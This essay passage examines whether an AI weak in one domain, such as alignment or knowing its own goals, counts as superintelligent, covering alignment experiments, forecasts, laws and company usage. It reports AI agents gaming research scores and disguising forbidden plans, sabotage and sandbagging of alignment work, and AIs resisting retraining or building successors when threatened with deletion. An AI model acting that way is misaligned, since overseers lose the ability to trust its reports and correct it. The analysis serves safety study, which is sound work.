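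The argument shows that a good planner has to predict its ordinary conduct well, but not that it has to foresee what it would do in a rare situation it has never met. The assistant could predict thousands of its everyday decisions correctly and be wrong only about the handover. Its research plans would work until then, so their success would give neither the assistant nor its overseers any warning.

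A planner can also manage without knowing its final goal. Money, information and computing power help with most goals, so a system can gather them before it decides how to use them. People also plan this way, as in the essay's example of someone who freezes their eggs because they may want children one day. That person can plan well only because they know they are unsure what they will want, whereas the assistant that gives a takeover a 1% chance doesn't know that it is unsure of its own goals.

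Self-knowledge involves more than one ability. A system can't plan competently without knowing how it ordinarily behaves, so the example system must know this to score 2 in nineteen domains. Planning depends much less on knowing what it would do with new powers, so the system could score 0.5 on that and still make excellent plans in every other domain.

A competent planner could also make up for poor introspection by listening to others. If the overseers have usually been right about the assistant's conduct, and they tell it that the chance of a takeover attempt is 40%, it should abandon its own estimate of 1%. It would then no longer be unknowingly misaligned, although it would have learned about its goals from others. A system that weighs evidence better than any human should be good at making this kind of correction. But overseers sometimes deceive AIs to test them, so the assistant may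 reasonably suspect that the 40% figure is another test.

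## A system that cannot solve alignment

Nobody has solved alignment for superintelligent systems, so an AI that fails to solve it may be no worse at it than people. Testers could justify the score of 0.5 in the 20-domain example only by showing that the best human group gets further with the same problem.

### What would count as a solution

In *What Is It to Solve the Alignment Problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts alignment as solved if people build superintelligent agents, can safely get those agents to do their best work, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence (such as cures for diseases) and avoid losing control. Losing control would mean that AIs seize power nobody intended them to have and humans end up sidelined or dead.

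Carlsmith doesn't count every outcome short of solving the alignment problem as a failure. People avoid the problem if they build no superintelligent agents at all. They handle it if they build such agents but can safely use them only for limited work, such as mathematics.

A stricter standard might require a solution to work for the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build, to give an AI exactly the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection, or to be cheap enough to compete with reckless developers. Carlsmith requires none of these, so an AI could solve alignment by his definition and fail by a stricter one. Competing with reckless developers also isn't purely a test of intelligence. If a system finds a safe method in March but a rival released an uncontrollable AI in February, the method comes too late, but that doesn't show the system is a bad researcher.

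### Three tasks that go by the name of alignment

An AI that works on alignment might be aligning another AI with human goals, aligning a successor with its own goals, or verifying that either attempt has worked.

To align an AI with human goals, a system has to understand what people want, including in situations they have never considered. It has to know its own goals to align a successor with them, so a system with poor self-knowledge would probably be bad at this too. Verification assesses a system without changing it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the end product of verification as an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming, that is, not pursuing a hidden objective.

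A system can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. If its only goal is to maximize a certain number, it may be able to pass that goal on to a successor much more easily than anything humans want. A verifier succeeds when it correctly reports that a new AI is unsafe, even though nobody has aligned that AI. A developer might also align an AI by luck and have no way to confirm it.

Skill at preserving its own goals could even make a system less aligned with human goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI able to change itself will fix whatever it regards as a flaw. If its developers had given it a little concern for people, the AI might decide on reflection that it would rather not have that concern.

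The example system's score of 0.5 could therefore mean several things. People who want to rely on its safety research need to know how well it can align AIs with human goals and verify the result. Its skill at passing its own goals on to a successor matters more for predicting whether it will build one.

### Failing and doing worse than humans

Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence reporting that it can't find a safe way to build a more powerful one. If it has really tried its hardest, he writes, "it’s not as though we humans would’ve done better". His definition of superintelligence requires an AI to be far better than any expert at "basically any cognitive task where such superiority is possible". A system can meet that definition and still fail at a problem humans would also fail at.

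But his reassurance depends on the AI being at least as good at alignment as humans are, and the example system isn't. When it reports that it found no safe method, the best human group might still find one.

To show that humans are better, testers would have to give both sides the same AI to align or examine, with the same tools and time, and they would need to know the right answer. They could train a hidden goal into a model and ask both sides to find it. If human auditors find the goal in 16 of 20 such models and the system finds it in eight, the system scores 0.5 relative to the humans. The result would be good evidence about planted goals, though goals that arise naturally might be harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest getting known answers from problems that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist can't, and from research that scientists completed after the AI's training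 data ends.

When there is no known answer, somebody has to judge the work, and they may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect that alignment solutions for superintelligence may rely on arguments humans can't follow. A panel of researchers could then give a correct solution a low mark, and the system's 0.5 would reflect the panel's limits. The panel is at least as likely to give a wrong solution a high mark, because developers train AIs on human approval, which rewards work that looks right to the judges.

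### Inability and unwillingness

A system might be able to align an AI with human goals but not want to. If it has different goals, it may strongly oppose creating a successor that works for humans. That unwillingness wouldn't count against calling it superintelligent, because definitions of superintelligence concern what a system can do.

Carlsmith draws the same distinction when he defines elicitation as an AI's performance when it tries its best. Testers see only how well the AI did, which is a lower limit on how well it could have done. No number of failures can therefore prove that it lacks an ability, though one clear success proves that it has it.

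Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways in which automated alignment research could fail. A scheming AI could sabotage it. The AI and its human colleagues could search honestly and know that they have found no solution. Or they could produce a convincing solution with a mistake that nobody notices. Sabotage and an honest mistake can look identical from outside, since both may leave the same subtle error in a report.

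Testers could compare the system's failures on similar tasks. Suppose it finds 90% of the planted errors in code that trains an image classifier, but only 40% of similar errors in code that trains its own successor. It evidently has the skill, so the gap suggests that it is holding back. A clever system might detect the comparison and do badly on both. Testers could also reward it for good work until it stopped holding back, but they would have to recognise good work, and in alignment they often can't.

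An unwilling system is no more useful than an incapable one to people who need alignment solved, and it may be more dangerous because it can competently sabotage their work. But only the incapable system has a weak domain. If testers can't tell which they have, they can't be sure the example system should score 0.5 rather than 2.

### Clever enough to rebel, but not to solve alignment

According to Bowkis and colleagues, a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence is to hand more and more of the research to AI. Some critics think this requires an AI clever enough to solve alignment but too weak to rebel, and they doubt that anyone could build one.

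The critics reason that solving alignment takes great skill at AI research and philosophy, and better judgement than groups of human experts have. An AI with those abilities, working fast and in many copies, might already be able to take over. They argue that it would also discover that its goals differ from those of its makers. Human instructions often conflict, so the AI has to keep weighing one aim against another, and it would use the same skill on its own aims. Its job would also be to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AIs. Even if a safe middle level of ability exists, the critics expect companies to race past it.

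The example system is probably clever enough to rebel but weak at alignment. The critics' argument doesn't rule out such a system, because they claim only that any AI able to solve alignment could also rebel. Some people expect the first dangerous AI to be like this, because taking over the world may be easier for an AI than building a more powerful one with exactly its own goals.

Some defenders of the proposal reply that they never expected the AI to be ignorant of its own misalignment. They would monitor it closely and get useful work out of it anyway, though they accept that this couldn't fully replace human researchers. They mainly hope to align an AI only slightly better than the top human experts, then trust it with the harder job of aligning its successors.

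The critics respond that people who could align such an AI wouldn't need its help. That would be true if alignment were one problem with one solution, but a method might work on an expert-level AI and fail on a far more capable one. People could then solve the easier problem and still need help with the harder one. The two sides also mean different things by alignment. The critics mean an AI that fully shares human values, while the defenders would settle for one that reliably does what people intend when they give it safety research to do.

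How much a modestly capable AI could help solve alignment depends on what kind of problem it is. Thousands of competent AIs could finish the job if it only takes a huge amount of steady work. But if it also requires a breakthrough, an AI able to make one may be too capable for humans to oversee.

None of this settles whether great general ability would make a system good at alignment. If it did, a system that scored 2 in nineteen other domains wouldn't score 0.5 in alignment. Alignment research uses programming, statistics and experimental design, so a system far better than humans at those should be good at much of it. Experiments with current models support this for some parts of the work but not others.

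### AI systems as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI could correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. The misbehaviour included deception, power seeking, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and started again. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the tests.

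Chen and colleagues scored each method on a test by the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For each failure, they combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

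The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero.

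Anthropic sees this "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence that AI can find promising methods for humans to refine. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the top-scoring method is. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of three percentage points, the best score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading companies might have more time and stronger incentives to develop good ideas.

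On deception, the size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends heavily on how the two are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over all the researchers' proposals, whereas the AI figure is an average over only the best method from each of several runs. The best AI method was only 20% better than the best human one.

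Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. DeepMind's rejected definition depended on whether a system performs virtually the same with and without human help, and the agents came close to that in this narrow respect. They still depended on humans for the tests, and all of them had read human research.

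The agents also tried to cheat. A monitor found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated the format of the tests in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a winner, but the researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

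In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and with around 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The difference in strength was small, 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's index. Sonnet also had a clear target because it optimised for the same audit. The audit covered only ten failures, and Anthropic's own training has to cover many more.

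### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with no score to optimise. The task was to answer the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power. Each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

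The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. None of the dozens of AI reviews recommended acceptance, yet both agents finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which used different software, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

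Claude Opus 4.8 thus beat the human ideas in one experiment and wrote unpublishable papers in the other. The table compares the conditions.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a named failure | Answer an open research question |
| Feedback during the work | A score after each attempt | Criticism from AI reviewers |
| Time for the AI | Up to 48 hours, five agents | Six days, one agent |
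| Time for the humans | Up to eight hours, no revisions | Months, with revisions |
| Who judged the result | Automated tests | Authors of the original papers |
| Outcome | AI ahead on all seven failures | Both AI papers rejected |

Part of the contrast comes from the humans having little time in the experiment they lost and months in the one they won. The reviewers in the second experiment also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a small sample, and companies have since released stronger models. Neither experiment shows how the best human group would compare with the best current AI if both had a year to work on alignment.

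But the agents' mistakes in the second experiment don't seem to come simply from a lack of time, since they stopped early. They could carry out a study but didn't recognise when an answer was good enough or when to abandon an approach. A model can evidently be good at programming without being good at these judgements. This makes the example system's profile more believable, at least for models trained roughly as current ones are.

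### Why a good score may not carry over

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are difficult for alignment when human judgement of them is systematically wrong, because developers can't use human approval to train an AI to do them well.

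One such task is deciding what a test result shows about an AI's real behavior. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the means to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how far the results apply. An agent can raise its score on an honesty test without knowing whether the test measures honesty.

Humans named the ten failures and chose the tests before Chen and colleagues' agents began. The choice of tests mattered, because when the agents optimised for a single test instead of several, their methods didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test. Other failures may appear only after days of work, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. A system could then improve at both alignment and other tasks,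 but more slowly at alignment.

Another difficult task is combining evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that a new AI is scheming, and ten research papers each make it twice as likely that the AI is safe as that it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But perhaps all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs work. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about

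0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5%,

or roughly fifty times higher. Every paper could be accurate within its own assumptions, and a reader who missed the shared one would still be dangerously overconfident.

Human research has the same problem, so the problem alone doesn't make AI worse than human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect it to be more severe for AI. Copies of one model share training data and therefore blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to check. They may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being evaluated that it is in a test.

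Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Scientists usually correct such errors because they keep testing their claims. With a powerful AI, researchers may discover the error only after releasing the system, when it is too late to try again.

Developers could deal with this in two main ways. They could train an AI on related problems with known answers and hope the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into parts that humans can check. Bowkis and colleagues think both approaches have serious weaknesses. Nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over to work they can't evaluate, and existing ways of dividing a problem don't handle pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions well. If either approach worked, the example system might close its gap quickly, because it already has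 most of the other skills it needs.

### Whether it would build a successor

Good inferred that a machine better than people at designing machines would start an intelligence explosion, but the machine may have a reason not to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens humans. Salib, a law professor, uses words such as "want" and "fear" to describe how a system acts, whether or not it has feelings. Joshua Gans had made a similar case with economic models, but he assumed that the AI couldn't solve alignment and could improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power.

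An AI cannot ensure that its successor will serve its goals just by giving it the same reward. In Salib's example, an AI earns reward for making paper clips. If each AI gets credit only for its own paper clips, the successor competes with the original for steel. Sharing a single reward doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI may not care about the reward its developers programmed. It may have learned to value something that went along with that reward during training, such as bending metal. A successor trained on the same reward might find that casting is faster and come to value casting instead, which the original AI would regard as a disaster because it values bending.

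Salib describes experimental evidence for this kind of drift, in which an AI got a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless. To pass on what it really valued, such an AI would have to find that goal in its own network, and people don't know how to do this either.

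The decision is a gamble. Let V₀ be what the AI expects to achieve without a successor, V₁ what an aligned successor would achieve for it, and V₂ what it would be left with if the successor were misaligned. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, building a successor is worthwhile when

p × V₁ + (1 − p) × V₂ > V₀.

Suppose V₁ is 100 and V₂ is zero. An AI that expects to achieve 80 on its own (V₀ = 80) should build a successor only if it is more than 80% confident of aligning it. If it expects humans to delete it soon, so that V₀ is only 1, it should build one if it is more than 1% confident. Salib's argument therefore gives an AI much less reason to hold back when it is under threat.

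He predicts an AI's behaviour from the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to understand the risk of doing so, and to align the improved version.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
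| Risk first, then the others in either order | Waits until it has both other abilities | Low |
| Alignment first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks an AI will most likely understand the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and solve alignment last. Understanding the risk should be easier than solving alignment because it is only part of that problem. He predicted that AI progress would pause at around human level "if AIs have their way". On this view, an AI's inability to solve alignment protects humans for a while, and an AI that solved it could improve itself without limit.

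The prediction assumes that AIs master easier problems before harder ones. Salib supports this by noting that each GPT model was better than the last at most tasks and worse at few or none. But a system with uneven abilities could learn to improve itself before it understood the danger. It might find better training methods by trial and error, much as Chen and colleagues' agents did, without considering what goals its successor would have.

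The system also has to know that it can't align a successor. If its chance of success is 5% but it believes the chance is 90%, it will go ahead and build one. A system that is bad at alignment is quite likely to be bad at judging its own alignment work. In the honest failures that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most, everyone is wrongly confident, so the system would have no reason to hold back.

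The system might not hesitate to make improvements that seem safe, such as running on faster hardware, making short-lived copies of itself, or building narrow tools that have no goals of their own. Salib replies that copies may compete if each one's goal refers to itself, and that a mind running at a very different speed might come to want different things. He also expects that building better hardware, perhaps including a chip factory, would give humans time to notice. These replies are weaker than his main argument, because an AI could delete its copies after each task, and a moderate increase in speed seems unlikely to change what it values.

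Others suggest that the AI could change itself in small steps, keep backups and undo any step that altered its goals. Salib, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, replies that the changed version would want to keep its new goals and so would not undo the change. This is a good reply if the changed version decides whether to revert, but a weaker one if the original sets up an automatic check beforehand. That check would still have to detect a change in goals, which is the verification task the system may be bad at.

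The restraint may also be weakest for the AIs that humans should worry about most. An AI with a simple goal that has nothing to do with people could pass that goal on fairly easily. One that cares about human welfare, which is more complicated, would have to be more careful. Salib doubts that AIs trained by current methods will have such simple goals, because what they learn is tangled and spread over billions of numbers.

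Humans may not let the AI decide whether to train a new model. They already train new models whether or not the old ones would approve, and they use the old ones to help. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's claim in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, and Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a stronger one because Anthropic's researchers gave it the task. Salib argues that AIs could cooperate to resist, and might do this better than humans. But if an AI refused openly, its developers would have a reason to retrain it. If it secretly did poor work on purpose, they might mistake this for a lack of ability.

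## What the label decides in forecasts, laws and company statements

Forecasters, legislators and companies all attach consequences to words like "superintelligence". Whether their definitions allow for a single failure can shift a forecast by years or determine whether a ban covers a system.

### Every task and every occupation

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform human workers. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2047. Others estimated when people could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2116.

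These answers don't fit together. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Both questions ruled out even a few failures, so neither was more lenient. The gap of about seventy years may come from what the respondents had in mind. Those who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and for a job that they thought would be among the last machines would master. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case will probably take "any occupation" literally, while "every task" is easy to read as "nearly every task".

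In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) cites the 2047 figure as a sign that many researchers take superintelligence seriously, but warns that such forecasts are sensitive to how questions are framed. AI Impacts also limited what "every task" covered by telling respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

A literal "every" makes forecasts later because the last item sets the date. If machines master occupation i at time Tᵢ, they have mastered all n occupations at

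T = max(T₁, …, Tₙ).

Suppose machines have a 99% chance of mastering each of 200 occupations by 2050. If the chances are independent, the chance of mastering all 200 by then is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Occupations share many skills, so the real figure would be higher, but a single occupation that takes longer to master would still delay the date when machines have mastered them all.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) applies a similar rule to AGI rather than superintelligence. It requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date for AGI's arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.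 Someone who accepts both of the experts' figures would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

The system in the 20-domain example might meet this definition, despite the word "every". If its weak domain is alignment, the best individual beats it, but the 90th-percentile alignment researcher could easily score below its 0.5. If its weak domain is knowing its own goals, no occupation corresponds directly. The closest is probably auditing AI systems, and the system may do well overall at auditing many different systems without being good at predicting itself. So a definition with no exceptions can still miss a weakness that no listed occupation tests, or one that shows only in comparison with the very best people.

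### One unmet test on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has a question about when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to meet all four requirements in the table and be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its exam answers or describe its progress in a game.

| Requirement | What could delay it besides a lack of ability |
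|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so somebody has to organise a comparable test |
| Score at least 90% on difficult Winograd questions, which ask what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to | Developers may no longer report results on an old test |
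| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Models trained on much of the internet have probably seen more than ten, and companies rarely publish their training data |
| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Somebody has to run the same system on a game from 1984 |

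On 26 July 2026, the median forecast of about 1,800 people was 23 August 2028. AI had already solved most of the problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which are far harder than anything on the SAT, so the forecast is not the date when AI will be able to do school mathematics.

Nothing limits how long a single unmet test can delay the answer. Suppose a system could already meet three requirements, and the chance that somebody demonstrates the fourth is 28% each year. The median wait is then

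ln(0.5) / ln(1 − 0.28) ≈ 2.1 years,

which is about the wait the forecasters expected. If the yearly chance is only 14%, the median wait rises to 4.6 years, even though the system's abilities are the same. A system could surpass humanity at science and leave the question open because its developer never tried it on Montezuma's Revenge, or because it had read too many old exams.

The SAT condition made more sense when Metaculus wrote the question, since it was meant to stop a system from passing by memorising answers. Precise tests also let strangers agree on whether a prediction came true, which is much harder with a phrase like "virtually all". But under a precise test, an exception that nobody cares about can count as much as one that matters.

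Metaculus has a harder question on the "first general AI system", and the median forecast in July was October 2032. Among other things, the system has to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so a superintelligence that couldn't get access to a robot would fail. It also has to answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average.

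### What the public documents cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to Rost, more than 133,000 people have signed the statement. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "Essentially all" leaves room for an exception, so the ban probably covers the example system. If the system fails at alignment or at knowing its own goals, scientists are also less likely to agree that it is safe, which would be a reason to keep the ban.

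US bills differ in how much one failure affects whether an AI counts as superintelligent. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds humans across most domains or tasks, and can potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A weakness at alignment wouldn't exclude the example system, because nineteen domains out of twenty are clearly "most". But all three conditions have to hold, so a system that could not work on its own for long would be outside the definition.

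In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). "Across domains" could mean in all of them or in many. If a court read it as all, the example system would escape that part of the ban, but the second part would still cover it if it could destroy humanity.

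The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include an AI's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions. The last two may be much too broad. Redwood Research has described current models that cheat without making it clear, which suggests that some existing systems can already deceive people. Whether Astra modified its own functions when it wrote new tools for the ARC games depends on the definition. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

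The White House uses the word entirely differently. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says would "replace the term 'Artificial Intelligence'" with "Super Intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term means whatever "artificial intelligence" means in an existing statute. That statute, the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. It doesn't require them to do this well. A program that recommends films could qualify, and so could a system that did worse than humans in all 20 domains.

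The order also told the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" by late November 2026. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and that only Congress can change the statute. A new definition could change which products fall under the laws that rely on the current one. If it required superiority in all domains, an AI with one weak domain could fall outside those laws.

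On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* lists the signatories, who came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Despite its title, the Accord applies to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", roughly the most advanced models of the day. A model doesn't have to be superintelligent to be covered, so failing at one task would not exclude it.

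Companies that follow the Accord monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent board committee. An outside auditor could be especially useful for a system that is poor at knowing its own goals, since its own assurances are unreliable. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". Arnold & Porter think they could still gain legal force indirectly, for example if customers write them into contracts or courts treat them as the normal standard of care.

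So the word had very different meanings in Washington within a week. Sanders and Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, and the president applied the term to all AI. A court would use the definition in the law it was applying, but a voter who hears that Congress may ban "super intelligence" could reasonably think chatbots are about to become illegal.

### From a future milestone to a product name

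In July 2025, before the government used the word, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company wanted to build "personal superintelligence for everyone". News outlets explained the term in three incompatible ways. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) quoted the definition given on the company's earnings call, "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". Fortune (2025) called the term vague and said it typically means vastly surpassing humans in virtually all domains. CTech's *Zuckerberg* described a milestone at which machines outperform humans in most domains.

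The example system fails Axios' version, probably passes Fortune's and clearly passes CTech's. An investor who read all three to learn when Meta expected to succeed could have found three different targets. Zuckerberg told investors that superintelligence was probably years away rather than months, and mentioned estimates of a few years and of five to seven years.

By April 2026, Meta was saying it would bring personal superintelligence to billions of users, according to exchange4media's *Meta on track for personal superintelligence* (2026). That autumn, Zuckerberg connected this goal to Muse, the company's existing line of models. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* quotes him as saying, "Muse is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone." This could mean that Muse is superintelligent now or that a later version will be. The remark doesn't suggest that Muse surpasses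 people in every way, which was the definition on the 2025 call.

SpaceX has put the label on an existing business. Its "Super Intelligence" segment rents out computing capacity and operates the chatbot Grok. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips* reports that the segment brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Renting out computers isn't a cognitive ability, so the question of how many domains a superintelligence must cover doesn't apply to this use of the label.

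Other companies were less consistent. *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크* (문, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports that Microsoft kept "AI" in its quarterly results but used "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders. Amazon and Alphabet also kept "AI" in their results. Musk told Tesla's investors that its humanoid robots weren't yet using any kind of advanced "AI or SI", as if the two were separate things.

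Political pressure explains some of this. Trump said at the United Nations in September that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the White House wants a term that conveys the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. In October, Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" to be "the enemy". Arnold & Porter advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, because the executive branch won't acknowledge the old term under the order. A company that writes "SI" in a government bid may only be using its customer's term. But this doesn't explain Meta's statements in 2025, more than a year before the order.

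In November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but a binding rule would probably require a formal process and an analysis of costs. Companies could also challenge the rule as compelled speech under the First Amendment. If such a rule survived, investors could no longer use the word to judge a product's ability, because companies would have to apply it even to products such as spam filters.

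Critics object both to the claim that AI is superintelligent and to making people use the term. The subheading of *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), in the defence magazine Defense One, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art". Amanda Caswell's opinion piece in Tom's Guide, *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, argues in its subheading that people "should expect evidence before accepting the upgrade". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes the journalist Billy Binion, who sees little difference between the president's demand and the language policing that people criticise in progressives.

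The term "AGI" changed in a similar way without any government order. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who thinks many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and in his view the first large language models were general although barely articulate. On this view the example system is almost completely general and highly capable, and someone who merges the two dimensions can't easily say which one its weak domain affects.

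### Naming the ability instead

Yudkowsky recommends relying less on the word "superintelligence". When someone claims that a problem will appear as AI approaches superintelligence, he wants them to name the ability that would cause it, since the problem will probably appear earlier.

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* explains that MIRI usually spells out what it means instead of using the term AGI. It also calls superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is "really" a general intelligence. They compare this with chess, where nobody can name the day computers reached human level, but the question was no longer interesting by the time computers could easily beat the world champion.

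Applied to the example system, the advice replaces one question about the label with several about particular risks.

| Risk | Ability it mainly depends on | Does the weak domain make the system safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping someone make a biological weapon | Biology and advice on laboratory work | No |
| Breaking into computer systems | Finding and exploiting security flaws | No |
| Rapid self-improvement | Designing better AI | Perhaps, if it is weak at alignment, knows this and holds back |
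| Misleading its overseers | Persuasion and planning | Not reliably; a system that doesn't know its own goals can mislead them sincerely |
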